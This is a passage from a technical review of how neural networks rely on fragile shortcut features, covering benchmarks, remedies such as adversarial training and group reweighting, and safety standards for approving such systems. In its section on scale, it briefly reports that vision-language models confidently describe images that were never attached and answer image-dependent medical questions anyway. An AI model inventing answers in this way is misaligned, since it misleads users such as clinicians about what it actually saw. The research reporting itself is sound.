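| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

The smallest model's gap of 56.9 points appeared only when the prompt included five sample questions with answers, so a prompt can add to the preference. In English, larger models clearly do better than the smallest, but the improvement levels off. Averaged over four ways of asking, the gap was 3.8 points for Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion.

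Size protected models less reliably in other languages. GPT-5.2's gap averaged 9.2 points across Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, the same as the much smaller Qwen3-8B's. With 1,425 questions per language, chance alone might produce a gap of about two points, so the 20.8-point gap in Chinese is too large to be explained by chance.

Li and colleagues say that models that reason at length before answering are nearly immune. For multiple-choice questions, their evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little gap to close. This evidence does not show whether reasoning would close GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese.

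Another position effect has become small. Earlier language models often missed a fact in the middle of a long prompt. Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by at most 2.7 percentage points in any of four languages. With 500 questions per language, differences of that size could be due to chance.

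### Answering image questions without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a more drastic test than rewording questions. They removed the images from medical questions that come with a scan or photograph. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 86.6% and 82.9% on questions from another medical journal, *JAMA*.

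Many of those questions describe the patient, so a good doctor could answer some of them from the text alone. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. They also shuffled the options, and in another version replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

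| Version of the 175 questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% |

A score of 37.7% on 175 questions is too high to be luck. It fell to chance once the familiar wrong options were gone, so the cue probably lay in the set of options as a whole. The same set might have been in the model's training data, or the model might have learned how question writers choose wrong answers for a given right one. The effect of reordering is less certain because it amounts to a difference of ten questions, although accuracy without images fell for every model in that test.

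These results do not show that GPT-5 ignores an image when it has one. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this as evidence of brittle associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. However, a model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 16.7%, so GPT-5 must have used the new image in many cases.

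Somewhat newer models behaved similarly. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six collections of image and video questions, with their reasoning modes on. Without any images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Guessing explains part of this result. For example, one collection has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that normally gets 75% of them right would keep two thirds of that accuracy by guessing at random.

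Asadi and colleagues' best evidence comes from a small language model that cannot process images. They fine-tuned it on the training questions of ReXVQA, a large collection of questions about chest X-rays, after removing the X-rays. On held-out questions, it did better than all the leading vision-language models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions must therefore contain strong clues to the answers. The pneumonia data had the same problem, since the hospital alone was a strong clue.

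Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a collection of microscope images, this left only 23% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The 23% and the 15.4% both exaggerate the problem. MicroVQA has five options per question, so three models guessing independently would get at least one correct answer on 49% of the questions, even if every question required the image. The filter also keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 had got wrong without the image, which lowers its score. The method is better for comparing models than for measuring how well any of them interprets images, and Asadi and colleagues recommend it only for comparison.

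Developers may miss some of these clues if they screen their questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower with that instruction than when it received the question as if an image were attached.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests why training permits this behaviour. For the usual loss, the lowest loss a model can reach while ignoring the image exceeds the lowest loss it can reach with the image by

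I(A; V | Q)

which is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the text makes both answers equally likely, ignoring the image adds 0.69 to the average loss. If the text alone makes "yes" 95% likely, it adds only 0.20, so training has much less reason to make the model use the image. More data of the same kind would not change this difference. Across ten subject areas, access to the image raised accuracy by anything from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, so the incentive probably varies just as widely.

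### Reworded and renumbered problems

If a model has memorised familiar problems, changing their names and numbers should lower its score. GSM-Symbolic, the best-known test of this, made 50 new versions of each of 100 grade-school arithmetic problems. All 25 models in the original study did worse on the new versions, and the paper concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of those models, allowing for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and about one would do so by chance. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which the original study had played down. After adjusting for number size, the effect was no longer significant in four of the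 eight.

This undermines the general conclusion about reasoning, but with only 100 underlying problems, a modest drop could fail to reach statistical significance. Długosz and colleagues also found different faults in different models. One small model recovered when the answer format made it list the known quantities first, and another when it could write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Two seemed to rely on patterns learned from familiar problems. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

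*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models on 4,473 other variations of the same 100 problems and also found that models fail in different ways. GPT-4o-mini failed on changes to a problem's context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled. The models reliably declined questions that lacked essential information, but did not reliably decline those with an impossible premise.

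Typing errors can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapped letters reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 grade-school problems from 90% to 70%, even when it worked step by step. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this figure does not describe current models.

Such problems may now be too easy to reveal much about the strongest recent models. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) built a version of GSM-Symbolic in 15 languages and used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for mistakes in it. They checked by hand every problem the model got wrong and found that some were ambiguous or incorrect. One problem asked how much more likely one roll of a die was than another, without specifying whether the answer should be relative or in percentage points. Counting such cases as failures of reasoning would make a good model look fragile.

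### When a changed answer does not reveal a fragile feature

Scoring can also create the appearance of instability. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 different phrasings. With a common scoring method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a remaining range of 17 points, which is impossible with that standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

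Most of the instability in this example therefore came from the scoring. People who checked a sample of the answers largely agreed with the judging model. But their labels also show some instability that better scoring does not remove. At least one of the 12 phrasings changed whether the answer was right for 27% of the questions, and for 48% in a set of hard science questions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain these changes. Average accuracy hides them because gains on some questions offset losses on others, much as two copies of an image network can have equal scores but make different mistakes.

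Even a real change of answer may not come from a fragile feature. If a model gives one answer a probability of 51% and another 49%, a slight shift in its representation can reverse the choice, even though no feature now points to a different answer. Models can also fail by mishandling the format rather than the problem. When Długosz and colleagues changed the layout of the worked examples, Llama-3-8B often returned an empty answer.

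A vision-language model might give the same correct answer with and without an image, so its output would not show whether it used the image when it had one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) proposes checking for this in the model's internal representations. However, its labels come from comparing the two outputs, so they are only a proxy for what the model used.

### Does scale remove the problem?

Larger models are less fragile in some respects, but the evidence does not support the idea that scale removes fragile features in general. The most systematic evidence of a benefit comes from Enevoldsen and colleagues, who found that size was the best predictor of success on the renumbered problems among the open models they tested. An increase of one standard deviation in log size raised the odds of a correct answer about sixfold.

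Larger size and step-by-step reasoning also narrowed the gap between languages with little text on the web and those with a lot, but had little or no effect on the disadvantage of languages whose grammar differs greatly from English. A 32-billion-parameter model did about as well in Marathi as a 10-billion-parameter model did in English. These gaps do not necessarily come from fragile features, since a model may have learned less Marathi, but they show that broad training data does not make models perform equally well in every language.

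Newer models are not always more cautious when information is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images without attaching them. The models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, and some newer versions did so more often than their predecessors. On the 175 medical questions that need an image, GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer. GPT-5 scored much higher by answering anyway, although declining would be safer in a hospital. Gu and colleagues still found real improvement across model generations, even in their stricter tests.

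Reasoning before answering does not help every model either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested whether models that rate how well a robot carried out an instruction change their ratings when the instruction is paraphrased but the robot's actions stay the same. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's ratings more accurate and less sensitive to the paraphrase, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less accurate and more sensitive.

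Vision-language models can also rely on misleading patterns in images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 such patterns in realistic image questions and found that even the best of 15 models frequently depended on them. Developers have since released newer models, so this result and the percentages for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 may not be current failure rates. But when the text of a training question nearly gives away the answer, the question does little to train a model of any size to use the image.

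## What reduces reliance on fragile features, and what does it cost?

A successful remedy for the hospital classifier would make it rely on the body sign instead of the scanner marker. Its accuracy would rise from 50% to 85% at the second hospital and fall from 95% to 85% at the first. The remedies below differ mainly in what a developer has to know before using them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand the worst changes within a permitted set. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks the resulting image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and any stronger attack researchers have found. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it lists an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.14% and 44.04% on the same measures, and the top-ranked network in April 2026 scored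 93.68% and 73.71%.

The table gives the leading results on three image datasets. The last column, from *VanillaBench*, is the average accuracy that robust networks lose on unaltered images compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

| Images and limit | Leader under attack | Leader on unaltered images | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 7.9 points |
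| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet score is probably too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone and a stronger attack can lower a defence's score. The defence is MeanSparse, which removes small variations from the inner features of an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its extra step. Stronger attacks also lowered the scores of two other defences on the leaderboard, one from 71.28% to 64.20% and the other from 18.50% to 7.40%.

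How much accuracy the CIFAR-10 leader loses depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. It is 1.1 points less accurate than the one on the leaderboard, but that network is much smaller. It is 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier in *VanillaBench*, which scores 99.5%, and makes more than 12 times as many errors. The theoretical bound described earlier applies only to an artificial task, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of this loss is unavoidable. Developers can recover some accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one, but they then have to run both. One such pair on RobustBench scores 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack.

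#### Compute and the limits of scale

Each training step usually includes a ten-step search for the worst change, so it takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Robust networks also need far more images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic ones to train the current leader in robustness. The training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

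They also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data to estimate what further scaling would achieve. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their fitted formula is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. The formula implies that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the leader used. This is a very long extrapolation from one family of networks, so the exponent is uncertain, but it makes simply scaling up the current method look impractical.

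The remaining 10% may not reflect a flaw in the network. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the leading network got wrong, and often failed to recognise the original class too. Assuming that people would recognise all the other images, Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy at 90.46%. They judged 727 images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or like another class. With these excluded, the network scored 79.49% and people 96.46%. The study is small, but it suggests that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what some of these tiny images show, and that not every successful attack of this size exposes a fragile feature.

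A different architecture has since brought a modest gain. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report 95.76% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. They made these measurements themselves in 2025, and the network was not on the April 2026 leaderboard. They trained it for 10,000 passes through the data. At their reported speed, that would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, assuming the usual 50,000 images per pass.

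Wu and colleagues also measured how much the synthetic images helped. A smaller network trained only on the original images scored 77.2% on unaltered images and 56.9% under a simpler attack. When nine tenths of its training images were synthetic, it scored 94.4% and 73.8%. Some of the loss of accuracy that adversarial training seems to cause may therefore be due to too little data.

#### Changes outside the permitted set

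Training against one kind of change does not guarantee protection from another. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes that networks can overfit to the type of attack used in training. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. As described earlier, it improved results on most corrupted medical images but can increase reliance on shortcuts.

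### Broader data and augmentation

Augmentation applies a random change t to each training image and keeps the label. Training then rewards a feature for its average agreement with the label over these changes,

E[ y · f(t(x)) ]

If an engineer pastes a random marker onto every scan from the first hospital, the marker no longer correlates with the diagnosis and the classifier uses the body sign. This takes almost no extra compute, but someone has to know that the marker is a problem and be able to change it without damaging the evidence of disease. That would be difficult if the shortcut were the sharpness of the whole image.

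Adding data from other sources does not require anyone to identify the marker. Suppose a share q of the training scans comes from the second hospital, where the marker is right half the time. In the combined data, the marker is right in a share of cases equal to

0.95 − 0.45q

The classifier follows the marker until the marker's accuracy falls below the body sign's 85%, which happens when q, the share of scans from the second hospital, exceeds 22%. At 10%, the marker is still right 90.5% of the time, so the classifier's decisions do not change. At 25%, the classifier follows the body sign and is 85% accurate at both hospitals. A network that can recognise the hospital, as Zech and colleagues' network could, might instead learn to follow the marker only at the first hospital. It would then score well at both, but nobody could tell from those scores what it would do at a third.

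For general photographs, larger collections help slowly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their six kinds of test image included overlaid geometric patterns, corruptions and artistic renderings, most of them easy to see. They measured how often a change made a network misclassify an image it had got right, and fitted

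average failure rate in % = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of images)

Over the whole range of dataset sizes, the fitted failure rate falls only from about 36% to 23%. In a separate fit for model size, it falls 13.4 points for each tenfold increase. Larger networks tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so neither fit isolates either effect. The best network, from the DINOv2 family, failed 10.3% of the time. Its training data was a curated collection about 155 times smaller than the one used for another family, which did slightly worse. Curation may therefore matter more than dataset size, although the two families also differed in how they were trained.

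Zimmerli and colleagues also trained networks on photographs covered with coloured geometric patterns. The networks generalised to patterns with new shapes but not new colours. Six people were more than 93% accurate at every pattern strength tested, so the images remained recognisable. The networks apparently learned to ignore the colours used in training rather than overlaid patterns in general.

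### Training for the worst-off group

If someone has labelled each training example with its group, training can aim at the group with the highest loss instead of at the average. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use the objective

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where E_g is the average over group g. After each step, the procedure gives more weight to groups with a high loss, so the next step concentrates on them. This method is called group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation.

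In the hospital example, the groups are the four combinations of diagnosis and marker. The original classifier is right exactly when the marker matches the diagnosis, so its accuracy on the worst groups is 0%. Worst-group loss is lowest when the marker has no weight and the body sign has its usual weight of 1.73. Accuracy is then 85% in every group, but average accuracy at the first hospital falls from 95% to 85%.

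Large networks can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves the loss near zero in all groups, so changing the groups' weights has hardly any effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed either strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large parameters, or early stopping.

A simpler alternative is to train on equal numbers of examples from each group. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) compares this with random sampling. On Waterbirds, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 44.7% to 89.0% and lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 92.2%. On several other datasets, worst-group accuracy stayed between about 50% and 65% even after balancing, so removing a known correlation does not always make the reliable feature easy to learn.

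Both methods need group labels for the training data, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) describes these labels as costly and labour-intensive to obtain. The methods also protect only the groups that someone chose to label. If the groups were defined by the marker, the model could still rely on a second shortcut in the sharpness of the scan.

### Retraining only the last layer

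Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, keep an ordinary network's representation fixed and train a new final classifier on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The new classifier can reweight the features but cannot add any that the representation lacks. If accuracy on the worst group rises sharply, the representation must already have contained a sound feature that the old classifier weighted too little relative to the shortcut.

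The hospital classifier works this way. Retraining it on balanced data leaves the body sign's weight at 1.73 and reduces the marker's from 2.94 to zero. The tissue-image experiment by Teney and colleagues also supports this explanation, because changing only the final classifier raised accuracy at new hospitals.

The success of a new final classifier does not show where the network learned the sound feature. Networks for Waterbirds usually start from parameters trained on ImageNet, and that pretraining may have supplied the features for recognising birds. In the experiments on simplicity bias, networks without pretraining learned nothing usable from the complex features. If a network has learned only the marker, a new final classifier will still do no better than chance at the second hospital.

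The method takes very little compute, but finding the balanced examples can take a lot of work. Suppose a hospital wants 100 patients for each of the four combinations of diagnosis and marker. The marker is misleading in two of them. If those two together make up 5% of patients, staff would have to check about 4,000 scans to find the 200 patients they need.

### Features that are stable across environments

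Invariance methods need to know only which environment, such as a hospital, each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation Φ and a final classifier w that solve

minimise Σ R_e(w, Φ) over environments e, subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in every environment

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. Suppose the body sign is right 85% of the time at two training hospitals, while the marker is right 95% of the time at one and 80% at the other. The best weight for the body sign is 1.73 at both. The best weight for the marker is 2.94 at the first and 1.39 at the second, so no single classifier that uses the marker is best at both. The method therefore has to drop the marker from the representation, although nobody has identified it as a shortcut.

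This works only if the marker's accuracy differs between environments while the body sign's stays the same. If the marker were right 95% of the time at both hospitals, it would look as stable as the body sign. If the second hospital's scanner showed the body sign less clearly, so that the sign was right only 75% of the time there, the sign's best weights would be 1.73 at the first hospital and 1.10 at the second, and the method would reject it as well, even though it is a sound feature.

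*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared specialised methods for domain generalisation with ordinary training. The researchers gave every method the same kind of network and the same opportunity to tune its settings, and they fixed the rules for choosing the final model in advance. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods. Some of the gains reported earlier had probably come from weaker baselines or from settings chosen using test data.

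There are also theoretical reasons to expect little gain. A large network can bring the loss close to zero in every training environment, which makes its final classifier nearly optimal in all of them even if it relies on a shortcut. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proved that even in a linear model, the method can choose spurious features if the environments don't outnumber the independent spurious features. Data from five hospitals might therefore not be enough to rule out ten such features.

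The comparisons may also have missed real gains. On a test collection where models with better ordinary accuracy also do better after the shift, avoiding a shortcut does little to improve accuracy after the shift. An average over the whole collection could hide an improvement on the kind of group Salaudeen and colleagues looked for. The results are strong evidence against a general improvement, but weaker evidence that invariance cannot help when the environments reveal the shortcut.

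### Can a remedy work without knowing the shortcut?

All the successful repairs in the hospital example produce the same classifier, but they need different information:

| Remedy | What the developer must specify |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The permitted changes and their size |
| Augmentation | Changes that leave the right label unchanged |
| Group DRO | The group of every training example |
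| Last-layer retraining | The groups in a small balanced set |
| Invariance | Environments in which the shortcut varies |

Broader data is a partial exception, since developers can add new sources without knowing which shortcut they will break. Developers can also use sharpness-aware training without specifying a perturbation, but as described earlier, it protects against bugs, not against reliance on easily altered features.

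Several methods are meant to repair shortcuts without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares seven repair methods, four of which need group labels only in the validation data. One of these four, Just Train Twice, trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first network got wrong. At the first hospital, those errors are exactly the 500 patients with a misleading marker. Giving each of them between 3.4 and 107 times the normal weight would make the new classifier follow the body sign.

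However, the developer still has to choose the weight. A developer who chose it by average accuracy at the first hospital would pick one below 3.4, and the classifier would again follow the marker, because doing so scores better there. Group labels in the validation data help prevent this by letting the developer see that this classifier fails completely for patients with a misleading marker, despite its better average.

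Other methods use no group labels, even for validation. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* places two earlier methods, GEORGE and ExMap, in this group. Evidential Alignment, from 2025, uses a network's uncertainty to detect and reduce its reliance on spurious correlations. Such methods can save a lot of labelling, but training data alone cannot establish which feature is spurious.

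Suppose the cue that is right 95% of the time were a real sign of disease, and the cue that is right 85% of the time were the scanner marker. The numbers in the training data would be the same. A method that gives more weight to the original classifier's errors would then make the classifier rely on the marker instead of the real sign. Its accuracy would be 85% at the first hospital and 50% at a hospital where the marker is unrelated to the disease, while the original classifier would have been 95% accurate at both. The method assumes that the feature a network relies on most is the unreliable one. That assumption is often reasonable, because networks are biased toward simple features, but checking it in a particular case requires knowledge from outside the training data.

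The usual tests cannot measure how often the assumption fails. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* evaluates methods on five datasets with known problems, such as backgrounds in Waterbirds and imaging artifacts in pictures of skin lesions, and measures the lowest accuracy across predefined groups. A good score shows that a method can find a known shortcut without being given labels for it. It is weaker evidence that the method can find unidentified shortcuts, because worst-group accuracy can't be computed on a dataset without known groups.

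## How can a safety-critical system be approved when its failures cannot be listed?

Most remedies protect only against changes or groups that someone has specified, so a regulator has to assume that a trained network still contains fragile features nobody has found. Conventional safety engineering offers little help here. Engineers start from a list of hazards, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian. They turn each hazard into requirements, assign those to components and check that each component meets them. In a hand-written program, a reviewer can trace a hazard to a single line of code, such as one that applies the brakes when an obstacle is closer than 30 metres.

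With a trained network, engineers can still name the hazard and state the requirement to detect pedestrians, but the chain ends there. Nobody wrote down how the network should recognise a pedestrian, and no line of code contains a rule for it. A reviewer can confirm that the software does its arithmetic correctly and still not know whether it would miss someone in front of an unfamiliar background. The hospital classifier that relies on the scanner marker has no broken part either. Engineers can therefore list the accidents they want to prevent, but not the inputs that would cause them.

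### What a clean test record can establish

Testing avoids the need for a list, since a system that never fails in enough trials must have a low failure rate. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln(0.05). After 10,000 trials without a failure, that bound is 0.03%. Claiming a rate below one in ten million takes 30 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes 47 million trials.

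The trials have to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 10,000 frames in under six minutes, but nearly all of them show the same street. The bound on the failure rate also applies to the whole mix of conditions tested. If 1% of 10,000 trials without a failure took place in snow, only 100 of them were in snow, and the bound for snow alone is 3%.

A bound on a system's failure rate, estimated from testing, applies only under the tested conditions. If a scanner marker matched every diagnosis at one hospital, a classifier that used only the marker would pass 10,000 trials there but could misdiagnose half the patients at another.

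The bound also holds only while the model stays unchanged. A retrained model can behave differently, so each time a developer retrains it to fix a failure, strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero.

### Miles and flight hours

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this to driverless cars, using the US figures for 2013 as their benchmark: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover.

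| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

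The first row comes from the 3/n bound, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. The last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance needed to show a difference in deaths would rise to 215 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

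Fleets have grown since then. The 3,871 vehicles in the Waymo recall for construction zones could cover 275 million miles in about four months at that pace, and 11 billion in a little over 13 years. The shorter distances are therefore practical, but only for cars already on public roads, and only if the company does not significantly change the driving software during the count. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the miles must include the same range and frequency of conditions that human drivers meet. A million miles in sunny suburbs would not support a claim about icy mountain roads.

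The same problem arose much earlier in aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing can confirm the failure rates expected of flight-control software. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure.

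Developers can repair each fault they find and project the improvement forward, but reaching the required failure rate this way can take far too long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug is harder to find than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take an average of 340,000 years.

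These results depend on how often a system acts. Butler and Finelli assumed a system that makes ten decisions a second. They calculated that a system making one decision a day could reach the same standard after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also holds that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In general, only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically, as Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

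A classifier for medical scans is closer to the slow system than to the aircraft. A computer could run millions of scans through it in a few days, but somebody has to know the right diagnosis for each scan, and the scans must come from the hospitals where doctors will use the classifier.

### What standards and laws ask for

Car makers have long used ISO 26262, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on dangerous faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it assume that the intended function is safe and guard against departures from it, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, covers systems that behave dangerously without such a fault. ISO lists a lack of robustness to varying sensor inputs and diverse surroundings among the possible causes,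 and considers these causes particularly relevant to machine learning.

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios directly, but for the unknown ones they have to evaluate the remaining risk. ASAM, which develops standards for vehicle testing, describes the goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones.

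The ISO standard covers much more than overall accuracy. If a car missed a pedestrian against an unfamiliar background because its network relied on the usual one, engineers would say the network had a performance insufficiency and the unfamiliar background was the triggering condition. However, the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and refers deliberate attacks to a separate standard. The same non-robust feature could therefore fall under one standard when glare disturbs it and under another when an attacker does.

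Developers also need a criterion for how much risk is acceptable. ISO's examples include a rate of one accident per given number of kilometres, with a test target of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Meeting that target means observing no failures, so the 3/n bound limits what the test can show about unknown scenarios.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to learned components. ISO concedes that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Developers must instead build a safety argument for their particular system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety analysis of datasets, which could reveal a shortcut, and the renewed approval of retrained models. But it leaves out the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks,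 so whether anyone looks for a given shortcut depends on the project. In February 2026, the specification was at stage 90.92, ISO's code for documents it intends to revise.

The EU AI Act addresses deliberate attacks more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, make it as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. Because the article explicitly mentions adversarial examples, it clearly covers non-robust features. The Act covers shortcuts only through the article's general wording on robustness and separate rules on training data. Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements.

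An amending law has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even then, Article 15 will not bind car makers directly, because the Act leaves vehicle requirements to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

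Under December 2024 guidance from the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise future modifications in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan must describe the modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can retrain the model within its limits without a new application. This addresses the problem that test results apply only to the model that was tested, provided the agreed tests would detect a new fault.

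Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on the life cycle of AI devices also recommends reporting results for relevant groups of patients and planning how to monitor performance after release. It emphasizes measured performance rather than the features a model uses. Reporting results by group can still expose a shortcut, as it did when Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia detector on one hospital at a time. It would not expose a shortcut that works equally well in every group tested.

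### Restricting where the system operates

A developer who cannot list a system's failures can limit it to conditions in which it has a good record. ISO calls the permitted conditions the operational design domain. For a driverless taxi, they might be certain streets, dry weather and speeds below 40 mph. The restriction makes the 3/n bound more useful, because the tests and the later use then cover the same conditions. Even the hospital classifier that relies on a scanner marker would remain 95% accurate if it were used only at the first hospital and that hospital kept its routines.

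The main objection is that people define the domain by conditions they consider important, while the network may depend on something else. A rule that allows only adult chest X-rays from a particular region would not have excluded images with black and white reversed or images with another hospital's metal token. If the first hospital replaced its scanner, the classifier could fail even though everyone had followed the rule.

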